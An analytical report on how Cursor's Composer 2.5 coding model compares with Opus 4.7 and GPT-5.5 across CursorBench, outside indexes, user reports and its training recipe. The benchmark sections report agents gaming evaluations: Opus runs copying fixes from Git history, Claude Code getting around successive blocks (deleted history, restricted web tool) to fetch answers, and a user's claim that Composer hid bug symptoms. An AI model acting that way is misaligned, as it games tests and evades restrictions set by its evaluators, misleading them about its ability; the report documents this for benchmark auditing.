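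Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, argues that a company that controls the tasks, the harness and the limits on each run can't offer the independence that makes public tests trustworthy. This is a fair criticism of CursorBench, but the public scores are less independent than it implies, because the companies mostly measured their own models on those tests.

### Composer 2.5 against five settings of Opus 4.7

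The launch table has two CursorBench scores for Opus 4.7. Cursor's (2026) full results page for version 3.1 has five, one for each effort level. Composer 2.5 has one score, 63.2%.

| Effort level | Opus 4.7 | Composer 2.5's lead over Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Composer 2.5's lead over GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 64.8% | −1.6 | – | – |
| xhigh | 61.6% | +1.6 | 64.3% | −1.1 |
| high | 59.4% | +3.8 | 62.6% | +0.6 |
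| medium | 52.7% | +10.5 | 59.2% | +4.0 |
| low | 48.3% | +14.9 | 48.8% | +14.4 |

Which model leads on CursorBench depends on the level at which Opus 4.7 runs. Composer 2.5 scores higher than Opus 4.7 at xhigh, the default, and at every lower level, but Opus 4.7 scores higher at max. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Composer 2.5 scored higher when every model used its default settings.

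The default comparison is more relevant to people who never change the setting. The comparison at max better shows how hard a problem each model can handle. It also lets Opus 4.7 do more work on each task, and Opus 4.7 cost more per task than Composer 2.5 at every effort level. Changing the effort level moves Opus 4.7's score by 16.5 points, ten times its lead or deficit in either headline comparison, so its CursorBench score means little without the effort level.

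Neither 1.6-point gap is good evidence that one model is better. Cursor warns under the table that "small differences in scores may not be statistically meaningful." Since Cursor doesn't publish the number of tasks, nobody outside the company can calculate the standard error. But readers can still estimate how many tasks the test would need for a gap to reach two standard errors.

With the simple formula used for the public tests, a 1.6-point gap would need more than 7,000 tasks. If the two models agreed on nine tasks in ten, the number would fall to about 1,600. Engineers have to supply and clean these tasks, so a set that large seems unlikely. By the simple formula, the 3.8-point lead over Opus 4.7 at high effort would need about 1,300 tasks, and the 10.5-point lead at medium effort about 175. Composer 2.5 probably outperforms Opus 4.7 at medium and low effort on this test. At xhigh and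 max, the scores don't show which model is better.

In the same table, the newer Opus 4.8 scored 63.8% at max effort, a point below Opus 4.7. It also scored a point lower at high effort, but half a point higher at xhigh. Either Opus 4.8 was no better at these tasks, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

### What happened on later versions

Cursor has changed the test three times since it launched Composer 2.5. The table below lists the model's score on each version, with the highest-scoring Opus configuration for comparison.

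| Version | What Cursor changed | Composer 2.5 | Highest Opus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (March 2026) | First set of version 3 tasks: editing, restructuring code and fixing bugs | No published score | Over 70% (Opus 4.7) |
| 3.1 (May) | Added understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and code review | 63.2% | 64.8% (Opus 4.7, max) |
| 3.2 (July) | Added following instructions and advanced tool use | 56.1% | 70.0% (Opus 5, max) |
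| 4.0 (September) | Added long tasks, including investigations, managing jobs and keeping to a design | 27.7% | 57.8% (Opus 5.5, max) |
| 4.1 (November) | Changed the instruction tasks and gave agents more time | Not listed | 58.1% (Opus 5.5, max) |

Cursor keeps making the tasks harder because an easy test can't separate good models, so Composer 2.5's fall from 63.2% to 27.7% doesn't mean that the model got worse. Composer 2's score also fell, from 61.3% on version 3.0 to 52.2% on version 3.1, though Cursor says the model was the same.

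Opus 4.7's scores changed too. In Anthropic's launch announcement in April, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model scored above 70% on CursorBench, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6. He didn't name a version, but the figure for Opus 4.6 matches version 3.0. A month later, Opus 4.7's best score on version 3.1 was 64.8%. Most of the gap of about 7 points between Truell's 70% for Opus 4.7 and Composer 2.5's 63.2% comes from the change of test.

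Comparing models tested on both versions is a better way to judge how one has held up. At max effort, Opus 4.8 led Composer 2.5 by 0.6 points on version 3.1 and by 6.2 points on version 3.2, where it scored 62.3%. Sixteen configurations (a model at a particular effort level) appear in both tables, and Composer 2.5 dropped the most, by 7.1 points. The other 15 dropped by between 0.4 and 5.9 points.

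Composer 2.5 therefore seems to be weaker at the kinds of work Cursor added. A small change in the overall score can mean a big difference on the new tasks. If the new tasks made up a quarter of version 3.2 and every model did as well as before on the rest, Composer 2.5 would have solved about 35% of the new tasks and Opus 4.8 about 58%. Cursor doesn't publish the real share or separate scores for each kind of task, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

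Composer 2.5's drop is not unusual enough to need a special explanation. GPT-5.5, which Cursor didn't build, fell by 5.9 points at xhigh effort and 5.4 at medium. Cursor's familiarity with the test may also have contributed, because developers who watch a test while they build a model tend to end up with one that suits that test, and fresh tasks remove some of the advantage.

Version 4.0 is harder than version 3.2, and all 26 configurations in Cursor's tables for both versions scored at least 21 points lower on it. Composer 2.5 lost 28.4 points, the second-largest drop, and fell slightly behind two configurations it had beaten in July, GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort. On long tasks, it now scores less than half as much as Opus 5.5 at max effort. Most of that gap comes from improvements in Anthropic's models since May.

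Cursor's tables for versions 3.2, 4.0 and 4.1 leave out Opus 4.7, so it can't be compared directly with Composer 2.5 on those versions. Opus 4.8 is a rough substitute, because the two Opus models scored within a point of each other on version 3.1 at the three highest effort levels. If Opus 4.7's scores had changed as Opus 4.8's did, it would have scored about 63% on version 3.2 at max effort and about 59% at xhigh, both above Composer 2.5's 56.1%. On that estimate, the claim that Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.7 at its default setting lasted for only one version of the test.

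The newest version is 4.1, and Cursor lists neither Opus 4.7 nor Composer 2.5 on it. A copy of the leaderboard in LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) still shows version 4.0 on 16 November, so version 4.1 probably appeared after that. The revision adjusted only one group of tasks and the time limit, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained 3.6 points at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 4.9 points at medium effort. A gap of a few points between scores from different versions therefore isn't evidence that one model is better.

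### The conflict of interest

Cursor advertises Composer 2.5 with CursorBench results, so it has a reason to want the model to score well. It also makes many decisions that could affect the score, including which tasks to use, what instructions to give the grader and when to publish a new version. Even without cheating, if two grading rules both seem reasonable, Cursor may find the one that favors Composer 2.5 more convincing.

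A more specific concern is how closely the test resembles Composer's training. Cursor trains its models in the same harness that it uses for CursorBench, on tasks meant to imitate real Cursor sessions. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor charts performance on CursorBench tasks during training and credits "careful domain benchmarking with CursorBench" for some of the result. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* also reported that Cursor uses the results to inform product and model updates. This is a sensible way to build a product, but a score that helped guide a model's development is weaker evidence of its quality than a score on a test its developers never consulted.

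The report on Composer 2 lets us look for such an advantage because it scores several models on both CursorBench and a public test, SWE-Bench Multilingual, all in Cursor's harness. Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 by 3.1 points on CursorBench 3.0 but trailed it by 2.1 on SWE-Bench Multilingual. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.2 points on CursorBench and trailed it by 1.1 on the public test. The shared harness can't fully explain why Composer 2 did better against these models on CursorBench, though it may suit Composer better on one kind of task than another.

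Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further. That training also raised the score more on CursorBench (25.3 points) than on SWE-Bench Multilingual (8.6 points).

These results suggest that Composer 2 had some advantage on Cursor's own test, though the gaps between it and its rivals are small enough for chance to explain much of them. The results don't show that the advantage was unfair, because Cursor wanted a model that was good at vague requests and large changes, and a model that met that goal would also do well on this test. The benefit might extend to teams whose work resembles that of Cursor's engineers, but perhaps not to teams with very different code.

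The comparison between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 shows no similar advantage. Composer 2.5's lead over Opus 4.7's default setting on CursorBench is almost the same as the 1.5 points estimated for SWE-Bench Multilingual in a shared harness. That estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to dismiss the CursorBench score as favoritism.

The rankings also suggest that Cursor did not invent its results, since it would presumably have placed its own models higher. On the version 3.1 page from June, eight configurations ranked above Composer 2.5, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. On version 4.1, the best result for Grok 4.7, a model from Cursor and its new owner SpaceX, ranks behind 21 configurations from Google and Anthropic. The test could still favor Cursor's models in a less obvious way, for example by ranking a model third when it should have come fifth.

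Anthropic's customer story calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it sells all the leading models. This is partly true, since Cursor also earns money from rivals' models and would annoy customers by steering them to a bad one. But the story advertises Claude Fable 5, which had just taken first place, so Anthropic had good reason to praise Cursor's neutrality.

### Cursor's own code in a model's training data

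A private test is only protected from memorization if the code behind it stays out of the training data, and Cursor has already failed once to keep it out. Cursor trained Grok 4.5, its next model after Composer 2.5, jointly with SpaceX's AI division. In a footnote to its launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. It acknowledged that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, said the exact effect was unclear, and left the benchmark out of the launch results.

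A model trained on that snapshot would have learned from some of the files, names and conventions of the project it was later tested on. In the retry task, that might help it find the build settings sooner. If the snapshot was taken after the engineer fixed the bug, the training data might even have included the fix. Cursor hasn't disclosed when the snapshot was taken or how many tasks it affected.

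Cursor later added Grok 4.5 to the version 3.2 table with an asterisk and the same warning. Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 66.7% at high effort. Cursor says it removed the data for future models. On version 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 40.4% at high effort, compared with 44.7% for Opus 5. Grok 4.6 could have fallen behind Opus 5 because the snapshot had inflated Grok 4.5's score. But Grok models may also just be worse at the long tasks in version 4.0, so this comparison can't measure the snapshot's effect.

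It isn't known whether Composer 2.5 had the same advantage, but there are some signs that it didn't. Cursor put asterisks on the three Grok 4.5 scores but not on Composer 2.5's score in the same table. When choosing a base model for Composer 2, Cursor tested candidates on its private codebase, which it treated as an "uncontaminated source", and it used the same codebase to measure progress during training. That only makes sense if the code was not in the training data. Composer 2.5 started from the same base model a few months later, and Cursor may well have kept the code out of the training data again.

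However, Cursor's launch post says Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It describes the tasks as "grounded in real codebases" but doesn't name the codebases or rule out Cursor's own. Cursor has also trained Composer models on interactions with real users, and the engineers whose sessions supply the CursorBench tasks are users too. Nothing published shows that test material entered Composer 2.5's training data by either route. Cursor's promise to remove the snapshot covers only models after Grok 4.5, and the company has said nothing either way about the model before Grok 4.5.

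## Tests run by outsiders and reports from users

The Coding Agent Index, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is the best outside check on Cursor's launch table. Artificial Analysis published a score for Composer 2.5 on 20 May 2026, two days after the model came out. Composer 2.5 took third place, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at high effort settings.

### The Coding Agent Index in May 2026

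Each entry in the index is a model in a particular harness at a particular effort level, so Opus 4.7 gets separate scores in Claude Code and Cursor CLI. According to Artificial Analysis, the first version of the index combined three tests. In SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, agents had to write code. Judging by the name, its tasks are probably a hard selection from SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of changes to real projects. The second test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Cursor also used. In the third, SWE-Atlas-QnA from the data company Scale AI, agents answer questions about how a codebase works.

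In the online shop, such a question might be why a refund restores the customer's discount code on some orders but not others. The agent would trace the code and write an explanation, without fixing anything. A language model then checks each answer against about ten criteria.

Artificial Analysis averages three attempts at each task, and each test counts for a third of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) gives these results for the two Composer models:

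| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | 12% | 47% | 35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64% | 66% | 2 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 69% | 72% | 3 |
| Coding Agent Index | 48 | 62 | 14 |

Opus 4.7 scored 66 at max effort in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 at xhigh effort in Codex. Both cost far more per task.

Opus 4.7 leads by a modest 4 points. If each test had about 100 tasks, the simple formula used for the public tests would give the gap a standard error of about 4 points, though that formula overstates the error. The result favors Opus 4.7 but is not conclusive.

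The lead also seems to come from only two of the three tests. Artificial Analysis describes Composer 2.5's 47% on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA as comparable to Opus 4.7's score, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* ranks Composer 2.5 first on that test. Composer 2.5's three scores add up to 185, while Opus 4.7's index of 66 requires a total of about 198. If the two models tied on SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Opus 4.7 must have been about 13 points ahead on the other two tests combined. That lead may be split unevenly between the two tests, but an average of 6 or 7 points is hard to reconcile with the near-tie on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's table. It is consistent with the suspicion that Anthropic's plain harness, with thinking turned off, lowered Opus 4.7's published score.

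### One test behind most of the gain

Almost all of Composer 2.5's improvement over Composer 2 came from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. On the other two tests, the average gain was 2.5 points.

The jump from 12% to 47% is much larger than any gain Cursor reported. The choice of hard tasks may be one reason. If Composer 2 narrowly failed many of them, a moderate improvement could turn a lot of those failures into passes. Composer 2 might also have had a specific problem with this test, since 12% is very low for a model that solved 73.7% of SWE-Bench Multilingual.

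Leaked answers are another possibility. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported on an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve, a company that had just released a competing test. SWE-Bench Pro's containers include each project's full Git history, a record of code changes that contains the developer's later fix, so an agent can look up the fix and copy it. Datacurve flagged more than 12% of runs by Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 for doing this.

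The Center for AI Safety hid the old history and blocked access to GitHub in its own runs, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It warned that the official copies of the test might still have the flaw. In May, Artificial Analysis hadn't yet added its checks for cheating. Leaks could have raised the scores of both Opus 4.7 and Composer 2.5, but none of these accounts gives evidence that Composer 2.5 copied a fix.

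On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Artificial Analysis found a much smaller gain than Cursor did. Cursor's scores rose by 7.6 points, from 61.7% to 69.3%, while Artificial Analysis's rose from 64% to 66%. A harsher set-up alone can't explain the difference, because Artificial Analysis scored the old model higher than Cursor did and the new one lower.

Chance could account for much of the 5.6-point difference between the two companies' measured gains. Random variation between runs gives a score from three attempts at 89 tasks a standard error of at most 2.9 points. If Cursor also made three attempts, the standard error is at most 4.1 points for each company's gain and 5.8 points for the difference between the gains. The standard errors are probably smaller than these limits. If they were half as large, the difference would be nearly two standard errors.

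Differences between harness versions may have contributed. Cursor's gain compares a March score for Composer 2 with a May score for Composer 2.5. The Coding Agent Index only began in May, so Artificial Analysis probably tested Composer 2 in a newer version of Cursor's software. If Cursor improved its harness between March and May, its reported gain would include that improvement, whereas both models would have benefited from it in Artificial Analysis's tests.

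The instructions and tasks may have differed too. An outside tester probably wouldn't add Cursor's advice about where to put files. Artificial Analysis describes its August update as "covering the full 89-task set", which suggests it had used only some of the tasks before.

The smaller gain probably better reflects how much the model itself improved at terminal work, because one outside company tested both models around the same time. But the 2-point figure is rounded and comes from a small test, and a real gain of 5 points would be consistent with both sets of results.

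### Opus 4.7 at lower effort and in Cursor's harness

Opus 4.7 beat Composer 2.5 at max effort in Anthropic's own harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which used a slightly later reading of the index, put Composer 2.5 at 63, Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. It also reported that Composer 2.5 scored higher than both rivals at lower effort levels, and also when they ran in Cursor CLI.

Opus 4.7 scored more than 4 points lower in Cursor CLI than at max effort in Claude Code. The change of harness may not explain the whole drop, because the Cursor runs may have used a lower effort level. *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, the Spanish edition of Artificial Analysis' index page, has a chart comparing Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, another coding harness. Artificial Analysis warns on the page that settings can change results significantly, even for the same model.

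These results favor Composer 2.5 for a programmer who works in Cursor and won't change tools. A programmer willing to use Claude Code at max effort gets a somewhat better agent in Opus 4.7. Similarly, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Composer 2.5 on CursorBench only at max effort. However, Artificial Analysis calls the medium-effort agents Composer 2.5's "peers", so Composer 2.5 probably led them on the index by much less than the 10.5 points by which it led Opus 4.7 at medium effort on CursorBench.

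### How the index changed after May

Composer 2.5 held third place on the original index for about a month at most. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, the test on which Composer 2.5 had done best against its rivals, with Datacurve's DeepSWE.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). Its tasks are longer than those in SWE-Bench Pro, though *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* notes that its prompts are briefer and less detailed. In Datacurve's results, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, 16 points more than its nearest competitor.

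Artificial Analysis's version history records the change of tests but doesn't list the scores before and after it. Based on the May scores, and with its other two results unchanged, Composer 2.5 would have needed to solve 47% of DeepSWE to keep its index score of 62. To match Opus 4.7 on the index, it would have needed to beat that model by about 13 points on the new test.

GPT-5.5 had scored no more than 47% on the old test, since Composer 2.5 ranked first. Replacing that result with 70% on DeepSWE would raise GPT-5.5 from 65 to about 73 or more. To match that, Composer 2.5 would need 81% on DeepSWE, well above Datacurve's best recorded score. Unless Artificial Analysis got very different results from Datacurve's, GPT-5.5's lead over Composer 2.5 grew well beyond the earlier 3 points.

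More changes followed. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced or regraded every part of the May index.

| Version (2026) | Changing code | Terminal work | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May) | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA, scored by criteria met |
| 1.1 (June) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Same |
| 1.2 and 1.3 (July) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Answer must meet every criterion |
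| 1.4 (August) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same |
| 1.5 (September) | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Grading matched to Scale AI's method |
| 2.0 (October) | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | New grading model, some criteria reworded |
| 2.1 (November) | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Same |

The July change alone could shift scores substantially. An answer that met nine of ten criteria would have earned most of the credit in June but none in July. A score of 62 on the current index is therefore hardly comparable to Composer 2.5's 62 in May.

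FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change, which is closer to what a software team wants than passing one hidden test. Artificial Analysis runs the test independently, but the tasks were chosen by its maker, Cognition, which sells coding agents that compete with Cursor's. When Cognition launched its model SWE 1.7 in July, Tenobrus (2026), a commentator on X, noted that Composer 2.5 looked "pretty terrible" on Cognition's tests after looking very good on Cursor's. Because a rival made FrontierCode, its results deserve about as much caution as CursorBench's.

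### SWE-bench Verified

Vals AI, another company that tests models, ran all three on SWE-bench Verified, the older test of 500 Python tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also splits the results by how long each repair should take.

| Expected time | Tasks | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 79% | 79% | 81% |
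| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 52% | 64% | 50% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| All tasks | 500 | 79.6% | 82.0% | 82.6% |

Opus 4.7 solved 12 more tasks than Composer 2.5, a gap of about one standard error. The two models did equally well on the largest group of tasks. On one-to-four-hour repairs, Opus 4.7 solved roughly 27 of 42 and Composer 2.5 solved 22, which accounts for about five of the 12 extra tasks. This difference is too small to prove much, but it is consistent with Composer 2.5's weaker results on later versions of CursorBench, which added longer tasks.

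Vals AI also used different harnesses, running Composer 2.5 in Cursor CLI and the other two models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. When Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 in Codex instead, the score fell from 82.6% to 76.4%, below Composer 2.5's. Each task took less than two minutes in Codex, compared with seven in mini-SWE-agent, so GPT-5.5 was probably doing less work on each one. Composer 2.5 might have scored higher or lower in mini-SWE-agent, but Cursor doesn't sell it in a form that would let outsiders check.

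OpenAI had already stopped using this test because of memorized answers, and in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* it urged other developers to stop reporting scores too. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because the best score has reached 97%. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A second score would help here because the two models' results differ by only 12 tasks.

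### SWE-rebench

The cloud company Nebius runs SWE-rebench, which collects new tasks to avoid memorized answers. In its *SWE-rebench* announcement, Nebius promises to update the benchmark frequently with tasks from active open-source projects and to record which tasks are older than each model. The tasks have the same form as those in SWE-Bench.

SWE-rebench runs every model five times on each task, with the same simple harness, prompt and 128,000-token context limit. It also lists complete products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as reference points, each in its own harness.

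In his conference talk, *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, 2026), Ibragim Badertdinov, who works on the benchmark at Nebius, describes how much can go wrong even with fresh tasks. One test required the exact wording of an error message, so it rejected correct repairs that worded it differently. In another case, a faulty container set dates in the 1970s and broke every test that depended on the time.

Agents also found the answers. Claude Code searched a project's Git history, found the later fix and copied it. After the team deleted the later history, Claude Code used its web tool to read the discussion of the fix on GitHub. When the team restricted that tool, Claude Code downloaded the same page from the command line. SWE-rebench now turns off the built-in web search in Claude Code and Codex. Its listed command for running Cursor has no equivalent option, although the team may block access in some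 other way.

The last results before Composer 2.5 cover 57 tasks from early 2026. SWE-rebench reported these scores:

| Model | In the simple shared harness | In a company's own product |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 58.4% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 62.8% | 58.3% (Codex) |
| Composer 2 | Not tested | 58.0% (Cursor) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | Not tested |

In this table, Composer 2 did badly against the models in the shared harness. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 7.3 points and scored no higher than Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built it from. Among the complete products, however, it tied with agents that ran much more expensive models.

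The comparison between products seems fairer, because both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost several points when run inside their makers' products. SWE-rebench suggests this happened because the products are designed for use with a human present. They sometimes ask a question or wait for approval, and an automated run can then end without a fix. Cursor may have lost points for the same reason. All of these gaps are imprecise because the test had only 57 tasks.

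In May, SWE-rebench added 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* names Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Cursor with Composer 2.5 among the agents on the updated leaderboard, but doesn't give their scores. Cursor's product page quotes Badertdinov on Composer 2.5's result. He called the model "very cheap and strong" and said that it scored higher than open-weight models, which anyone can download. He didn't say that it matched Opus 4.7.

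SWE-rebench flags a result as possibly contaminated if it includes tasks older than the model's release. Nearly all of the 110 tasks were older than Composer 2.5, and many were also older than Opus 4.7. The flag doesn't mean that either model was trained on the repairs, since companies often stop collecting training data well before a release.

When SWE-rebench later tested Opus 4.8, the model solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 and used more tokens, according to TheWinCentral's *GPT-5.5 vs Opus 4.8 SWE-rebench results*. GPT-5.5 also ranked above that spring's Opus models on DeepSWE and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

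### What users reported

Cursor's product page quotes several customers. Kyle Cesmat, an engineering manager at Coinbase, calls Composer 2.5 the "most cost-competitive model at the frontier of intelligence". Austin Ray, an engineer at Ramp, says it was well timed for companies that want more value from their AI spending. Will Newton, a product designer at Amplitude, says he was delighted with it after about three hours of use.

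Only Morgan Linton, chief technology officer of Bold Metrics, compares Composer 2.5 directly with Opus 4.7. Linton thinks Composer 2.5 plans better, works faster and uses fewer tokens.

These quotes are weak evidence because Cursor picked them, and it could have filled the page with praise even if most people who tried the model disliked it. The customers don't describe the tasks they gave the model, and three hours is too short to find out whether its code causes trouble later.

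Cursor's forum has a wider range of opinions. The company opened a thread there, *Share your Thoughts on Composer 2.5!*, and asked for both praise and criticism. Forum users are not a random sample either, because they had all already chosen Cursor and people with strong opinions are more likely to post. But many of them describe what they asked the model to do and what went wrong.

Much of the praise is for handling routine work at a low price. One user gave Composer 2.5 about 80% of their work, including bug fixes, features from tickets, and turning designs into code. When its plan failed, they had GPT-5.5 correct the plan and then let Composer 2.5 carry it out. Another user, on Cursor's forum, had been spending $1,000 to $2,000 a month on GPT-5.5 and Opus models and expected almost the same results from Composer 2.5 for $200. A third called it "as good as a medium effort flagship model",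 which is close to where Artificial Analysis placed it.

The complaints are mostly about larger or subtler jobs. One user asked Composer 2.5 to fix a security flaw that let customers change an item's price data, and it wrote more than 500 lines of what the user called a mess. Given the same prompt, Opus 4.6 at high effort fixed the flaw in about ten lines. This is only one case, but it is one of the few in which someone tried both companies' models on the same problem.

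Another user asked Composer 2.5 to merge two versions of a process in a program's backend, a job of about 3,000 lines. The model's first attempt appeared to work, but it then needed about 50 rounds of fixes after review by humans and Cursor's automatic reviewer, Bugbot. The user thought the overall design was strong, but the model often corrected a mistake in one place and left it in another, or got the error handling wrong. Simple tests missed these bugs, so a benchmark that relies on one or two hidden tests could miss them too. The user doesn't report trying Opus 4.7 on the same job, and it might also have needed many fixes.

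Other posts describe similar weaknesses. One user said the model made beginner mistakes, such as querying a database once per list item instead of fetching all the items at once. A graphics programmer on Cursor's forum wrote that it "fixed" bugs by hiding their symptoms, and that its reported equality with Opus wasn't real. Several users wanted it to think longer before changing code.

Some users differed from Linton on planning, keeping Opus for that step and using Composer 2.5 to carry out the plan. One rated Composer 2.5's attention to detail at about 95% of Opus 4.7's but never left it to work alone, because a single misunderstanding could waste hours. The same user felt able to trust Opus or GPT after a quick look.

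A few users reported that Composer 2.5 got worse after several good days. One said that it left functions almost empty despite a detailed specification. Cursor updates Composer models using real user sessions, sometimes several times a day, so the model could have changed after Artificial Analysis tested it. The users could also have moved on to harder tasks or had a run of bad luck. It's unclear from their posts which of these happened.

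Later commenters on Cursor's forum were still divided. One had switched to Composer 2.5 for everything, while another stayed with GPT-5.5 because they found it more reliable. Others liked Composer 2.5's price but needed a stronger model to fix its code. One user who used Opus 4.8 for those fixes concluded that the combination saved no tokens and doubled coding time.

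## How Composer 2.5 was trained and what that explains about its scores

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to pay for the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from huge amounts of text. Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in March, after reports that Composer 2 used its model. Moonshot's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), describes an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

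### The base model

Kimi K2.5 is a *mixture of experts* model that uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, about 3%, for any one token. Its layers contain 384 small networks, called experts, and a gate picks eight of them for each token, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or about 64 billion operations in this case. If every parameter were active, each token would take about 2 trillion. The provider still needs enough memory to hold all the parameters, but many customers' requests can share that memory.

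This is one reason Cursor can sell the model cheaply. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 4.7, so we don't know how much of the price gap this explains. In its report on Composer 2, Cursor guesses that the model is smaller than rivals of similar ability.

Cursor also considered DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 as base models. On a private quiz about code libraries, Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2%, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek was better at predicting Cursor's own code and at keeping track of a file through many edits. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Opus 4.6 scored 88.9% on the same quiz, so Cursor started with a model that had somewhat less knowledge of code libraries than Anthropic's.

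Cursor says on its product page that 85% of Composer 2.5's total computing went into Cursor's additional training. If the other 15% is all Moonshot's, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot did. Cursor doesn't publish the amounts behind the percentage, and it's unclear whether they include the training of Composer 2. The figure also doesn't mean 85% of the model's ability comes from Cursor, because the later training uses a lot of computing for each thing the model learns. The model has to work through a whole programming session to earn a single reward.

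### Pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning

Cursor described its two main training stages in detail for Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe with some additions.

In the first stage, continued pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a large collection of text that is mostly code. For Composer 2, Cursor did most of this training on passages of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000, and finished with a short round of example coding tasks. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model learns libraries and common coding patterns at this stage. It doesn't yet learn to tell correct code from incorrect code.

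To check whether this stage was worth the expense, Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three amounts of continued pretraining and then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also received higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Rush reports the same relationship in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and Cursor adjusts the model's parameters based on how well each attempt went. Cursor runs these attempts on virtual machines connected to a copy of its production system, with the same kinds of tools that customers' agents have.

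Suppose the model tries to fix the online shop's discount bug eight times, and two attempts pass. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus that average:

A = r − r̄

The two passing attempts get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

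Cursor also subtracts a penalty for long work. The penalty depends on x, a weighted total of the attempt's tokens, tool calls and turns:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Cursor chooses k and q to set how the penalty curves. With k = 1 and q = ½, for example, the first three units of work add 2 points to the penalty, and the next five add another 2. Wasted steps therefore add the most to the penalty on easy tasks, while on hard tasks the model can keep working with little extra penalty. This makes the model quicker and, since customers pay by the token, cheaper to use.

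A long job can also outgrow the 200,000 tokens that Composer can take in at once. During training, the model writes a summary of its work when it runs out of room and continues from that summary. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so training favors summaries that keep what the model needs next.

### Hints at the point of a mistake

When a model gets a single reward at the end of a task, it is hard to tell which step went wrong. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets a "Tool not found" error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one bad call barely affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage it.

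For Composer 2.5, Cursor added what it calls targeted textual feedback. This method inserts a hint, such as a reminder that lists the available tools, into the turn where the model made a bad tool call. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the probabilities of the model without the hint (the student) toward those of the same model with the hint (the teacher), for that turn only.

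Say the student gives the missing tool a 60% chance, a valid search tool 30% and everything else 10%, while the teacher gives them 5%, 85% and 10%. Training reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which the usual version of this method measures as

Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

The distance here is about 1.18, and it would be zero if the student's and teacher's predictions matched exactly. After enough such corrections, the model should pick the valid tool without the reminder.

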